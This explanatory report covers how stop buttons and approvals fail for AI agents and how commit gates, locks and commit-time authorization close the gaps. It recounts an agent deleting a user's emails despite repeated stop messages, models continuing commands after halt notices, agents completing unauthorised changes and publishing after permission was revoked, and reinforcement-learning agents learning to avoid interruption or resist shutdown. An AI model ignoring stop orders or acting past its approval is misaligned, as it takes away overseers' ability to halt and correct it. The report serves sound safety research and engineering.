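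Khan removed the consequential tool from one task, so that combining calls carried no risk. These three models still made no combined request in 90 trials, so their low rates were not due to caution. GPT-4o combined calls in 12 of 15 trials. Khan then accessed the three models, or newer versions of them, by other routes. Llama's rate of combined requests rose from nearly 0% to 8%, Gemini's rose to 2%, and DeepSeek's stayed at 0%.

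Next, Khan connected live models to LangGraph and ran the three tasks most likely to cause problems. In a separate experiment, models received a support ticket with a hidden instruction to issue a refund.

| Model | Combined calls across ten tasks | Effect executed during the pause, three tasks | Refund executed during the pause, hidden instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 133 of 300 runs | 95 of 100 runs |
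| Llama 3.3 70B | 8% | 56 of 300 | 19 of 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 26 of 300 | 7 of 100 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2% | Not tested | 0 of 100 |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 0 of 300 | Not tested |

Across the three tasks, an effect executed during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs (18%). This happened every time a model combined the calls. GPT-4o gave similar results on LlamaIndex Workflows (121 of 300 runs) and LangGraph.js (143 of 300).

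Khan chose the three tasks because they had produced combined calls before, so the rate for ordinary work should be lower than 18%. The workflow also had a fixed shape, with the approval step on one branch and the consequential action on the other, and the model determined only whether the two branches ran together. The random workflows suggest that if the approval had been attached to the consequential action itself, the action would have waited and only harmless lookups would have gone ahead. The runs confirm that the failure occurs with real models, but they do not measure how often a refund runs before its own approval is given.

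The more worrying case is a reply with two consequential calls, such as the payment and the email, where only one needs approval. Khan's results for this case conflict.

GPT-4o and Claude mostly took consequential actions one at a time on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations for shops and airlines by other researchers. The two models called tools in 431 replies, often making several lookups at once. Of these replies, 71 requested a consequential action, and none of those also included a lookup. GPT-4o requested two or more consequential actions together in 9 of the 52 replies where it requested any, and Claude never did.

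Khan then gave GPT-4o five kinds of task that plainly call for two actions, such as deploying software and notifying the team, or merging code and announcing it. The model requested both actions at once in all 500 runs.

These results are compatible. In a customer-service conversation, the model usually has to learn something before it can take the next action. When someone asks it to deploy and notify, it already has the information it needs, so it can request both actions in the same turn. Khan points out that 45 of the 115 shop tasks in τ-bench and 15 of the 50 airline tasks require at least two consequential actions. Such tasks are therefore common in the benchmark, but the model can perform the actions in separate turns, and GPT-4o usually did.

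For the purchasing agent, "pay this invoice and tell the supplier" belongs with the 500. The company should expect the email to go out while the payment waits for approval, at least with GPT-4o. That is a 2024 model, and newer ones may combine calls more or less often. The framework's part in the failure does not depend on the model's age, and developers can also write parallel branches into the workflow themselves.

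### A comparison with Temporal

An engineer might respond to this by moving to a *durable-execution engine*, which records every completed step so that a long process can survive crashes. Khan ran the same four types of test on Temporal, one of the best-known such engines, after switching off its automatic retries so that they could not cause repeated effects.

Temporal did not repeat the effect when Khan shut down the program running the work, started a new one and made it replay the whole history. Temporal used the effect's recorded result instead.

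It did not solve the other problems. An effect in a parallel branch committed while the workflow waited for approval, and a later rejection could not undo it. Khan does not consider this a breach of Temporal's documented guarantees, since nothing in the documentation implies that waiting in one branch pauses the rest.

The Temporal server can deliver a cancellation to a running task only in reply to a *heartbeat*, a short message that the task sends to the server. A task that sent heartbeats stopped cleanly, but an otherwise identical task without them committed its effect after the caller had received notice of the cancellation. A task that overran its time limit also committed its effect after the caller had received notice of the timeout. Temporal's documentation describes both behaviours.

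A company whose main worry is paying the same invoice twice would gain a lot from such an engine. A company that needs a stop button would have to add heartbeats to every slow task, and would still need a way to hold back the effects of parallel tasks while an approval is pending.

### Reports from users and responses from maintainers

Khan also searched the six frameworks' public issue trackers and found 13 reports that directly describe one of these failures. Six are about repeated work on resume, five about parallel approvals and two about cancellation. All 13 come from the LangGraph, LangGraph.js and LlamaIndex trackers.

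The user reports on resuming and cancellation support the probes well. One user found that a resumed run started again from the beginning. Another found that a LlamaIndex handler ran to completion after its run had been cancelled or had timed out. Khan's test found no such problem when LlamaIndex runs timed out, but that result may not hold for every kind of tool.

The five reports on parallel approvals are weaker evidence. They describe answers reaching the wrong approval request and similar confusion, but none describes an action going through while the user was still deciding. Khan suggests that users may not notice when this happens, or may blame the tool, which is plausible but hard to test. The only evidence for this failure is therefore Khan's own experiments.

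Thirteen reports also can't show how often these problems occur, because nobody knows how many runs had no trouble. Most users never file a report, and LangGraph's tracker supplies the most cases because it is the largest. Khan does not estimate the rate for agents in production.

LangGraph's maintainers have merged a partial fix for single approvals, and in January 2026 they closed three bugs in the handling of parallel approvals. An enhancement request for a general solution remains open. Khan tested two LangGraph releases and found the same behaviour in both.

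Nobody seems to have rerun the full set of probes independently, and the frameworks change quickly, so individual entries in the table of results may already be out of date. A company can test its own version in an afternoon with a tool that waits ten seconds and then writes a line to a file. In separate tests, it can run the tool alongside an approval step, cancel it after two seconds, and run it with a three-second time limit. If the line appears when it shouldn't, the stop function does not prevent the tool's effects.

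## How the agent itself responds to a stop

The stop functions in agent frameworks act on the program around the model. A user can also tell the agent to stop, for example in a chat message. This works only if the model reads the message and then requests no more tool calls.

### An agent that kept deleting email

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest emails in her inbox to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she approved. It trashed or archived hundreds of emails anyway, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. Yue sent it several messages from her phone telling it to stop, but it continued until she ran to her computer and killed the processes.

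Yue says her inbox was so large that it triggered *compaction*, in which an agent's software summarises the earlier conversation to make room for more text. The summary left out her instruction to wait. This could explain why the deletions began, but not why they continued after her new messages. The Indian Express' *When AI agents misfire* describes screenshots in which the agent kept going despite repeated commands, but it isn't clear when the model read each command.

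The agent's own account is also poor evidence of what the model had in its context during the deletions. When Yue asked it afterwards whether it remembered her instruction, it replied that it did and had violated it, but she had just repeated the instruction in her question.

Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that readers told Yue OpenClaw's program recognises a plain "stop". PC Gamer's *Meta AI safety director watched OpenClaw AI 'speedrun' deleting her inbox* (2026) says her screenshots show variations such as "do not do that", but never the word by itself. If the readers are right, "stop" alone would have stopped the program, but any longer message relied on the model to act on it. Someone watching their email disappear is unlikely to think of that distinction. PC Gamer also raises the possibility that the episode wasn't real, and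 all four reports rest on Yue's posts and screenshots.

### What interruptions teach a learning agent

An agent might also carry on because its training gave it an incentive not to stop. Orseau and Armstrong examine this possibility for *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent uses numerical rewards to learn which actions to take.

In their example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside then, a person has to shut it down and carry it indoors, so it earns nothing. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, ignoring the walk to the door. Since this is less than 0.6, the robot learns to stay inside, even though its owners shut it down only to keep it dry.

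They use an even simpler case to prove that this bias can be permanent. An agent can stay in one state and earn 0.9 per step, or earn 1 per step by also visiting a state where people may interrupt it. If they interrupt it, it earns 0 for that step. Each later reward counts half as much as the one before. Without interruptions, visiting the other state is worth 2 in total and staying put is worth 1.8. If interruptions happen at least half the time, visiting is worth less than 1.75. An agent that takes interruptions into account will then stay put, so nobody will ever interrupt it again.

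Orseau and Armstrong call an agent *safely interruptible* if, despite interruptions during learning, it ends up choosing as well as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. Whether an agent has this property depends on how it learns. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run reward from taking action *a* in state *s*. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target. With *r* for the reward just received, γ for the discount on later rewards and s′ for the next state, the targets are:

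- Q-learning: r + γ · (the highest Q(s′, a′) for any action a′)
- Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next

Suppose a person interrupts the agent in state s′ and forces it to take a poor action. Sarsa uses the value of that action in its target, so it learns to avoid s′. Q-learning uses the value of the best action in s′, whatever the agent was forced to do. Q-learning is called *off-policy* because it can learn the best behaviour while the agent behaves differently.

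The theorem for Q-learning requires bounded rewards, a learning rate that shrinks at a suitable speed, and finitely many states, each reachable from every other. The agent must also keep trying every action in every state, while its own choices settle on whatever looks best. Sarsa is not safely interruptible under these conditions, but a small change makes it so. When a person interrupts the agent, the modified version calculates its target with an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced action.

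Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker result, which holds on average over time, for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. This shows that even a highly capable agent need not learn to resist interruption. But they leave open whether all learning algorithms can be fixed so easily, including *policy search*, which adjusts behaviour directly. Developers commonly use methods of this type for reinforcement learning on language models, so the Q-learning theorem offers little assurance about today's agents.

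### Incentives inside the stop window

These theorems assume that an interruption replaces the agent's next action. In a stop window, however, an agent may learn of the stop order while it can still act. Orseau and Armstrong left a similar case for future work, in which interruptions are announced in advance, but the notice in a stop window is very short.

Suppose the purchasing agent maximises reward, gets a reward of 1 for each payment, and has one invoice left. At step 1 it sees that the accountant has pressed the button, and at step 2 the stop takes effect. The agent pays the invoice at step 1, because paying gets it a reward of 1 and complying gets it 0.

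Blocking some late payments does not change this choice. If the system blocks each late payment with probability q, attempting one is still worth 1 − q on average, which is positive unless q = 1. A penalty p for each late attempt changes the choice once p exceeds 1 − q. The penalty must exceed 1 if the system blocks no late payments, but only 0.1 if it blocks 90% of them. Better enforcement therefore makes it easier to train an agent to comply, provided the training detects every attempt.

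An agent that expects to be stopped may also hurry to act before the stop comes. Suppose it earns a reward of 1 for paying an invoice at step 1, or 1.2 for checking the invoice first and paying at step 2. If a stop comes between the steps with probability s, the expected reward for checking first is 1.2 × (1 − s). This is less than 1 when s is above one sixth, so the agent would learn to skip its checks if stops were frequent.

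Indifference to interruption removes this reason to hurry. An agent that chooses as though no stop will come checks the invoice, because doing so earns 1.2 and paying immediately earns 1. But indifference doesn't make the agent obey a pending stop. If it ignores the stop, it expects to earn 1 whether it pays now or at the next step, so even a slight discount on later rewards makes it pay now. In earlier work, Armstrong proposed compensating an agent for the reward it loses through an interruption. Complying would then also earn 1, so the agent would have no reason to prefer it to paying.

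*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes a corrigible agent, meaning one that accepts correction and shutdown, with a positive reason to defer to humans. Its reward is a weighted sum of five scores, which measure whether it waits for a human's decision, keeps the off switch usable, tells the truth, avoids irreversible changes and does its task. The weights decrease in that order, with gaps large enough that success at the task can't make up for a failure to defer.

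The score for irreversible change is the average amount by which an action is expected to change the ratings of a list of other goals, each rated from 0 to 1. If the late payment takes one of ten goals from 1 to 0 and leaves the rest alone, its score is 0.1. With a weight of λ on this score, paying earns 1 − 0.1λ, so the agent complies once λ is greater than 10.

But this penalty is the same whether or not a stop is pending, so with λ above 10, the agent would not pay honest invoices either. If the list has no relevant goal, the payment has no measured impact and the penalty has no effect.

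Nayebi's proposal solves this problem with the deference score, which gives the agent +1 for waiting and −1 for acting without an answer. Suppose deference has weight α, the task has weight 1 and the other scores are equal. If the accountant would refuse the payment, paying without an answer earns 1 − α and waiting earns α, so the agent waits when α is above one half. It can still pay honest invoices, because the accountant can approve them.

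Nayebi proves that, with the full set of weights, the agent always waits when it can. The proof covers a single round in which the human answers before the agent acts, so there is no stop window. A second theorem limits the probability of failure to a constant times the size of the errors in the agent's learned scores and planning. Nayebi also extends the approach to many steps and to agents that create other agents.

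The results on Q-learning, Sarsa and Nayebi's agent are theorems, so they hold whenever their assumptions do. The thresholds for the purchasing agent are calculated from invented rewards. They show how a stop window could give an agent a reason to act before the stop takes effect, but experiments are needed to show whether language models behave this way.

### A halt in the middle of a server check

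*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, June 2026) tested whether models stop when they receive a halt notice partway through a task. Each model had to check a server's disk space, memory, load and busiest processes, using read-only commands it chose itself. After its first or second command, it received the notice, an instruction to issue no more commands and report what it had done.

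The notice came at the end of the command's output in half of the runs and as a message in the conversation in the other half. Munirathinam ran each combination of model (GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini), timing and channel five times, and later reran the command-output version on Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini. A separate test used six models and a simulated task.

| Test | Where the halt appeared | Issued no further command | Mentioned the halt |
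|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | Command output | 0 of 20 runs | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | Conversation | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, rerun | Command output | 16 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| GPT-4o-mini, rerun | Command output | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Six models, simulated task | Tool output | 28 of 120 | Not reported |

The two OpenAI models never stopped in the original test. They issued about 2.5 more commands on average after being told to halt, which was roughly the rest of the check. When the instruction came through the conversation, they tended to finish the job and then mention the request to stop.

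A model has good reason to ignore orders in a tool's output, because anyone who controls a web page or a file could put "stop" in it and sabotage an agent that always obeyed. Munirathinam acknowledges that a malicious server could use the signal to manipulate agents. This risk doesn't justify the model's behavior in the 20 runs in which the halt came through the conversation and the model evidently understood it.

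Gemini stopped in all 20 of its runs of the simulated task, so not every model fails this way. The other five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-4.1, each stopped in between 0 and 5 runs.

Munirathinam concludes that such requests work less well during a task than before it starts. In another experiment, where a notice at login asked agents to stay off the server, four models withdrew in 66 of 80 runs. But Gemini complied more often during the task, stopping in 16 of 20 runs, than at login, where it withdrew in 11 of 20. With so few runs, this difference could be chance. GPT-4o-mini withdrew every time at login and never stopped during the health check, so a company can't assume that a model that obeys one kind of request will obey the other.

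The health check was short and harmless, and a model that ran two more lookups before reporting the halt may have been finishing the check or ignoring the halt. The experiment cannot distinguish between the two. A model might be more careful with payments, but it might also be more likely to continue after a halt if the task were longer. Munirathinam cites a much larger study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, with over 100,000 trials, in which several models resisted a shutdown that would have left their task unfinished.

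### Notices that an approval no longer holds

Santos-Grueiro tested a narrower kind of stop on mostly newer models. The system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before its task) allowed the model to make a change only while the change was still approved and the conditions behind that approval still held. Partway through each of 18 tasks, Santos-Grueiro withdrew the approval or changed one of those conditions. The model then received a factual notice, could look up the current status with a tool, or had no signal.

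Each model had 36 runs per condition. The table shows how many ended with the task complete but the change no longer authorised, on a service that did not block such changes.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool available | Looked up the status after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 | 6 of 36 |
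| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 34 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 | 12 of 36 |

Fable's totals are smaller because its provider refused many of the requests. Its zero therefore comes from a selected set of runs.

The runs without a signal are weak evidence about obedience, because in many of them the model could not have discovered the change. In 14 of the 36, however, it could have done so with its ordinary reading tools. GPT-5.6 Sol still completed 8 of those 14 without authority, and Sonnet completed 9. They had seen a valid approval earlier and did not check again.

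Notices greatly reduced unauthorised completions. For a fairer comparison, Santos-Grueiro also paired runs in which the model had behaved identically up to the change and the notice arrived before the model had sent any write. In these pairs, Sonnet's unauthorised completions fell from 29 to 0 out of 34, and Gemma's from 32 to 8 out of 32.

A status tool helped only if the model used it. GPT-5.6 Sol nearly always did, but Sonnet checked it in a third of its runs, and its failures fell only from 30 to 22. An accountant who wants to stop a payment is better off notifying the agent than updating a page the agent could check.

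A model can also score well by refusing everything. In a separate test, Santos-Grueiro showed the models records and had them commit or abort each one. GPT-5.6 Sol committed only 4 of the 215 records marked invalid, but it also aborted all 54 valid ones. The notice results don't have this weakness, because every model except Qwen completed nearly all the tasks in which nothing changed.

These results are much better than Munirathinam's, and the reason is unclear. The models are mostly newer, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since Claude Sonnet 5 stopped in at most 5 of 20 runs of the simulated task, while Sonnet 5.5 made no unauthorised change after a notice. Santos-Grueiro's models had also been given the rule in advance, and the notice concerned the change they were about to make. A company that relies on such messages should at least put the rule in the system prompt,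 where it is more likely to persist than an instruction in a long chat.

### Why a compliance rate is not a response bound

A compliance rate measures how often a model obeyed in a set of trials, but doesn't guarantee that it will obey the next stop. Santos-Grueiro calculates that Sonnet's 0 failures in 36 runs are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 10%. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in 1,000 stops, a company would need about 3,000 independent trials without a failure. Even then, the result would apply only to that model, with similar tasks and wording. Nayebi's theorem for imperfectly learned scores has a similar limit, because it bounds the probability of failure, not the time a stop takes.

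Neither experiment measured how many seconds a stop took. A model can't respond to a message until the harness includes it in a request. If the accountant's message arrives just after a worker starts a 30-second payment call, and the harness waits for that call to finish before querying the model again, the payment will commit before the model receives the message.

A model also can't take back a call that the program has already sent. Of Qwen's 15 unauthorised completions in the notice condition, 12 happened because the model had requested the change together with the preparation step, before any notice could arrive. Once those requests were sent, even perfect obedience to the notice would not have prevented these 12 completions.

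A model that obeys the stop message is still useful, because it requests fewer new payments afterwards and can report what it has done. But the company should calculate its response bound as if the model ignored every message. The 45-second bound for the purchasing agent is calculated this way. In Munirathinam's simulated task, the models stopped by themselves in 28 of 120 runs, while a harness that ended the loop as soon as the halt appeared stopped all 120.

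## Checking for a stop at the moment of commit

Ending the model's loop prevents new requests, but a worker that already has a payment call can still pay. Suppose each worker reads the stop flag immediately before it sends a payment order to the bank:

| Second | Event |
|---|---|
| 4.99 | A worker reads the flag and finds it clear |
| 5.00 | The stop order arrives and sets the flag |
| 5.01 | The worker sends the payment order |

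The payment goes through although every component worked as designed. Another check at 5.005 would catch this stop but miss a stop that arrived at 5.007. Programmers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use race*, and shortening the gap between the check and the payment doesn't remove it.

Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured how much such a check helps. They ran sixteen kinds of scripted operation on a PostgreSQL database, such as deleting a file or granting a role, while another program changed the data. When they placed each change exactly between the check and the write, 45.5% of trials ended in an unsafe write, the same share as with no check. When changes arrived at random times, at most 0.2% of attempts ended in an unsafe write with the check, compared with up to 66% without it. A late check is therefore well worth having if nothing better is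 available. But it can't guarantee that every write is safe, and a fraudster who can influence the timing could try to make a change land between the check and the write.

### Putting the stop and the commit in order

A stop cannot come between the check and the commit if a single component records stops and commits effects, and handles one at a time. The check and the commit are then one atomic step. For example, the component refuses a payment if it has already recorded a stop, and any payment it handles first was made before the stop.

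A database lock can do this. The program that records the stop and the program that records the payment must both lock the same row, and the second to do so has to wait for the first.

Putting the check and the write into one database command isn't always enough. Zheng and colleagues tested a command that deletes a file only if no job refers to it, with the references stored in a separate table. The command started while another program was adding a reference, waited for that program to finish, then used a snapshot of the references from before the addition. In all 100 trials, it deleted a file that was still in use. The error disappeared when the deletion first locked the file's row, which the other program also had to lock, before checking for references. A stop flag stored in a different table from the payments could fail in the same way.

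Locks are less reliable across several machines, because a worker holding a lock may freeze and resume after the lock has passed to another worker. A *fencing token*, a number that increases each time the lock is granted, lets the storage system reject late writes from an earlier holder. Suppose a lock service gives worker A permission to write, with token 7. A freezes, so the service gives the permission to worker B, with token 8. When B writes, the storage system records 8 as the highest token so far. If A then resumes and sends its write with token 7, the storage system refuses it, even though A's software still treats the permission as valid.

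To stop the agent with tokens, the company has to raise the lowest token number the payment service accepts from 7 to 8 and give the agent no new token. If only the lock service receives the new minimum, the payment service will keep accepting requests with token 7.

The harness, not the model, should attach the number. Zheng and colleagues tested two versions of a similar check, which refuses a write if the record's version number has changed since the agent read it. When the harness kept the version number, no unsafe write got through in the tested conditions. When the model supplied it, 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe write. One small model, Phi-4-mini, wrote a different number from the one it had seen in 43.7% of its proposals, and sometimes the wrong number happened to match the record's new version.

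### SoundGate

Khan's repair for the framework failures is SoundGate, a commit gate that runs as a separate program. Before a tool causes an external effect, it submits a request with the name of the run, a key that identifies the effect, and a mark that shows whether the effect needs approval. The gate keeps four records: cancelled runs, released effects, rejected effects, and effects waiting for a decision. It handles each request in this order:

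1. If someone has cancelled the run, the gate refuses the effect.
2. If the gate has already released this effect, it refuses the request as a duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected the effect, the gate refuses it.
4. If the effect needs approval, the gate holds it.
5. Otherwise, the gate releases the effect, and the tool may perform it.

Cancelling a run also drops the effects that the gate is holding for it, and a later approval can't bring them back. A lock makes the gate handle one operation at a time, so a cancellation and a release can never overlap. If a thread keeps running after a cancellation and then submits its payment, the gate refuses it at the first step.

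The gate identifies an effect by its run and its key together. If it used the key alone, a rejection in one run could block a legitimate payment in another.

Khan repeated the live-model experiment on LangGraph with every effect passing through the gate, and no effect executed during the approval pause in any of the 1,200 runs. The gate also blocked every failure Khan had measured in the six frameworks.

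However, the gate has no record of which runs are paused, and it holds an effect only if that effect is itself marked as needing approval. If the purchasing company requires approval for a large payment but not for the email about it, SoundGate releases the email while the payment waits, as LangGraph did. The company would have to mark the email too, and the accountant would then have to reject both or cancel the run.

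### Serialise, leak or ask for admission

Khan bases the design on the argument that a framework with parallel branches has only three options when one branch pauses for approval. It can make the other branches wait (serialisation), let them act during the pause (a leak), or require a verdict from an admission component outside the step's schedule. Khan states this as a formal proposition, which also assumes that nobody can answer an approval request until the framework returns control to the calling program.

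In the proof, Khan concludes that there is a leak if nothing forces the other branch's effect to wait. If the step's own schedule forces it to wait, that is serialisation, and if something else does, that is an admission component.

The first of these inferences doesn't always hold. If nothing forces the email to wait, it can go out during the pause, but a slow email tool and a quick accountant might still produce the right order by luck. The proposition is therefore true of designs, since a framework that is guaranteed never to leak must use serialisation or an admission component, but it doesn't describe every run. This makes no difference in LangGraph, where the whole round of parallel work ends before anyone sees the approval request.

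Serialisation may also slow the agent down less than Khan suggests. The branches would have to wait only at their commit points, so they could still look things up, compute and draft in parallel. A branch that needs the result of its own payment to continue would lose time, but many branches would lose little.

A framework could have the admission component built in. The proposition doesn't show that the component must be a separate program, and Khan doesn't claim this. Khan gives two practical reasons for keeping it separate. A company can install it without waiting for every framework to fix its own code, and it keeps working when the framework changes.

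### A payment released before the stop and sent after it

SoundGate gives permission, but the tool performs the effect. This leaves another gap:

| Second | Event |
|---|---|
| 4.98 | The gate releases a payment |
| 4.99 | The worker's computer freezes |
| 5.00 | The gate records the stop |
| 9.00 | The computer recovers and the worker sends the payment |

Khan says the gate cannot undo "an effect already released and in flight at an external service". This applies to a payment order already sent to the bank. In the table, however, the order is still on the company's own computer for four seconds after the stop, so the company could have withheld it.

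SoundGate's verified properties don't rule out this payment, because they concern the gate's verdicts and the gate gave this verdict before the stop. The payment still breaks the rule that no irreversible effect may commit once the gate has recorded a stop, and it can also break Khan's own requirement that no effect lands after the caller sees the cancellation. With the gate in place, the race between the stop and the payment happens after the verdict instead of before it.

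The new gap between the check and the action is usually tiny, because the tool acts as soon as the check passes. But the gap has no upper limit. A computer can freeze for any length of time, and a badly written tool might run the check and then spend 20 seconds preparing the payment.

The company can shrink this gap by having the gate send the payment order itself, so that no worker can hold a permission and use it later. It can close the gap only if the service that makes the change also checks for the stop.

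### Commit-time authorization

Santos-Grueiro puts the check in that service and calls the approach *commit-time authorization*. In the same atomic step as the write, the service looks for a complete justification for this exact effect. A justification is complete if it meets five conditions:

- The approval is still live and names the whole effect.
- The facts behind the approval, such as the version of a record, are still current.
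- Any steps that had to come first are finished.
- The request matches the approved effect in its target, operation and content.
- Nobody has cancelled the run or branch that sent the request.

Someone who wants to stop an agent can use the last condition, or revoke the approvals.

The service requires a single justification that meets all five conditions, or in symbols, ∃J ∀k: J meets condition k. The weaker rule ∀k ∃J would allow a different justification for each condition, so it could authorise an action that no live approval covers. Suppose the accountant approves an invoice for €900. The supplier changes it to €9,000, and a manager approves the new version but then withdraws that approval. The accountant's approval is still live, and the manager's withdrawn approval names the current version. A system that checked these two facts separately would pay €9,000, although the only live approval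 is for €900.

This works well when one database holds both the approval and the record to be changed. If two services hold them, the service that makes the change can't lock the other's data. Santos-Grueiro's solution is a *reservation*, a short-lived, single-use permission for one exact effect. The approval service issues it after checking the justification, and the other service uses it up in the same atomic step as the write.

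Revoking an approval does not cancel a reservation that the approval service has already issued. If the reservation lasts τ seconds and each service's clock is within ε seconds of the true time, the write can happen up to τ + 2ε seconds after the reservation was issued. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, a reservation issued at tick 10 expired at tick 12, and revoking the approval at tick 11 did not prevent the reservation from being used. With one-second reservations and clocks accurate to a hundredth of a second, the purchasing agent could make a payment up to 1.02 seconds after the approval service received the stop.

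Very short reservations can expire before they are used. When reservations lasted 100 milliseconds, almost all failed on a desktop computer where sixteen workers shared one process, because that process typically took 342 milliseconds to use one. On cloud machines with a separate process for each worker, more than 95% succeeded.

### Enforcement tests

Deployed products have acted on approvals that no longer held. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 published security fixes for three AI agent products, Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In five cases, an approval stayed in effect after something changed. For example, OpenClaw could run a script that someone had rewritten after the user approved it. In the other twelve, the product did something that the approval had never covered. Thirteen of the fixes concern OpenClaw, so the collection can't show how common the problem is in other products.

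Santos-Grueiro then compared several protections on a system with separate approval and ticket services. Five models prepared a change to a ticket, and the experimenter revoked the approval either before or after the last check. Each entry below was the same in all 15 runs:

| Protection | Approval revoked before the last check | Approval revoked after the last check |
|---|---|---|
| None | Change applied | Change applied |
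| Atomic check of the ticket's version only | Change applied | Change applied |
| Recheck by the agent's program | Refused | Change applied |
| Recheck of both services, without a lock | Refused | Change applied |
| Reservation | Refused | Refused |

The atomic check in the second row is useless here because it checks the ticket, and revoking an approval doesn't change the ticket. The last row looks better than it should because every revocation came before the approval service issued the reservation. The test therefore doesn't cover the period in which a reservation can remain valid after its approval is revoked.

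Santos-Grueiro tested a common approval step in LangChain, which shows a person the proposed change, waits for the answer, and then carries out the change without looking at the data again. Santos-Grueiro changed the data or the approval between the proposal and its execution. In 23 runs, LangChain carried out 28 changes that were no longer authorised. In matching runs, an added commit-time authorization check blocked all 28. A better model would not have helped, because the model had no turn between the change in the data and the execution.

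The task in the OpenHands experiment was to fix a bug in a Python library, test the fix and publish it to production. In some runs, the owner revoked the permission to publish before the agent got that far. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each had four such runs without a permission check. They published in all 12, and all 12 versions passed the software's tests. With the check, none of the revoked deployments went through, and all 12 permitted ones did. Qwen and Gemma rarely got as far as publishing, so their results are weak evidence.

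After a refusal, the three successful models published to a test site instead in 11 of 12 runs. This was allowed, because the instructions named the test site as a fallback and publishing there had its own permission. But it shows why a stop order has to cover more than the action that prompted it, since an agent that is refused one action can still try another.

These experiments mostly confirm that the software applies its rule. Santos-Grueiro acknowledges that some of the protected results are perfect by construction, because the service and the scoring program used the same definition of an unauthorised change. The unprotected results are more informative because they show how easily such changes get through ordinary approval steps.

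### Complete mediation and what defeats it

Both designs depend on complete mediation, meaning every covered effect must pass the check. If even one tool can call the bank directly, the agent can use it to make a payment after a stop has been issued.

In Khan's tests, the *wrapper*, the code that makes a tool check with the gate before it acts, took only 22 lines of Python. Finding every tool that needs a wrapper takes much more work, and Khan considers this the main burden of installing the gate. A program that scans the source code can find direct calls to known tools, but it misses calls that the code assembles while running and calls inside other companies' libraries. A general command-line tool is especially risky because it can contact almost any service for which the agent has a password.

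The operating system can enforce the rule more reliably. On Linux, a company can block every network connection from a worker except the one to the gate. A tool that someone forgot to route through the gate then fails with an error instead of making a payment unnoticed. Khan ran the five Python frameworks under such a block, and all the repairs still worked.

Those tests used scripted effects that needed no outside connection. A real worker under the same block couldn't reach the bank even after the gate had released a payment, so the company would need a component outside the block to send the payment. If the gate does this and also stores the bank password, the worker can neither bypass the check nor delay a released payment.

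A network block doesn't cover shared files. Suppose a worker writes payment orders to a folder, and another program uploads everything in the folder to the bank each evening. The payments go out even though the worker never contacts the bank. Khan tested a stricter block on files, local connections between programs and shared memory. An unprotected tool got out through all three, but the block stopped a restricted tool each time. With this block in place, the company can allow a worker to write to one particular folder, as long as no other program acts on its contents. Otherwise the check for a stop belongs in the upload program.

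The hardest case is an outside service that offers no suitable check. A bank, for example, won't look up the company's stop record before it accepts a payment order. At best, the company can make its own gate the last component before the bank, but a payment order that passes the gate just before the stop can still reach the bank just after it.

The company could make the gate keep its lock until the bank has answered, so that the gate can't record a stop while a payment is under way. In Zheng and colleagues' database tests, a lock made the conflicting change wait until the agent's write was finished. The payment would then officially come before the stop. But the accountant would gain nothing, because a bank call can take 30 seconds and the stop would have to wait for it. It's better to record the stop at once and accept that one last payment order may be on its way.

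### How often a guard refuses safe actions

A check at commit can also refuse actions that would have been harmless. Zheng and colleagues compared three kinds of guard on matched pairs of changes, one harmful to the pending action and one harmless. For instance, before an agent publishes a data snapshot, the snapshot may fail validation, which should block publication, or someone may add an audit note to it, which should not.

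| Guard | Refuses the write if | Harmless changes that led to a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Global counter | Anything in the system has changed | 100% |
| Version check | The record has changed | 80% |
| Condition check | A listed safety condition no longer holds | 0% |

These percentages come from 1,600 trials per guard. None of the guards allowed an unsafe write under the conditions the researchers listed in advance. The rates depend on which harmless changes the researchers chose, so a real company's rates would differ.

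The condition check protects only against dangers that somebody has thought of, so it is not as clearly the best guard as it first appears. The researchers also tried five dangers missing from the list, such as an expired approval and an exhausted quota, and the condition check missed all five. The two cruder guards caught three of them, because those three happened to change the record.

A version check can block a lot of work when many workers use the same record. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, sixteen workers at a time tried to change one record, each with permission for its current version. The first succeeded and changed the version, so the service refused the other fifteen. If every payment updated the version of the company's account record, the purchasing agent's 20 workers would constantly block one another.

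A stop check by itself rarely refuses a safe action, because it tests only whether someone has stopped the run, and a harmless change to an invoice doesn't affect that. Such refusals come mainly from the other things a company checks at the same time, or from a stop that covers more than it needs to. For example, a stop for all agents would also block the payroll agent, even if only one run needed to be stopped.

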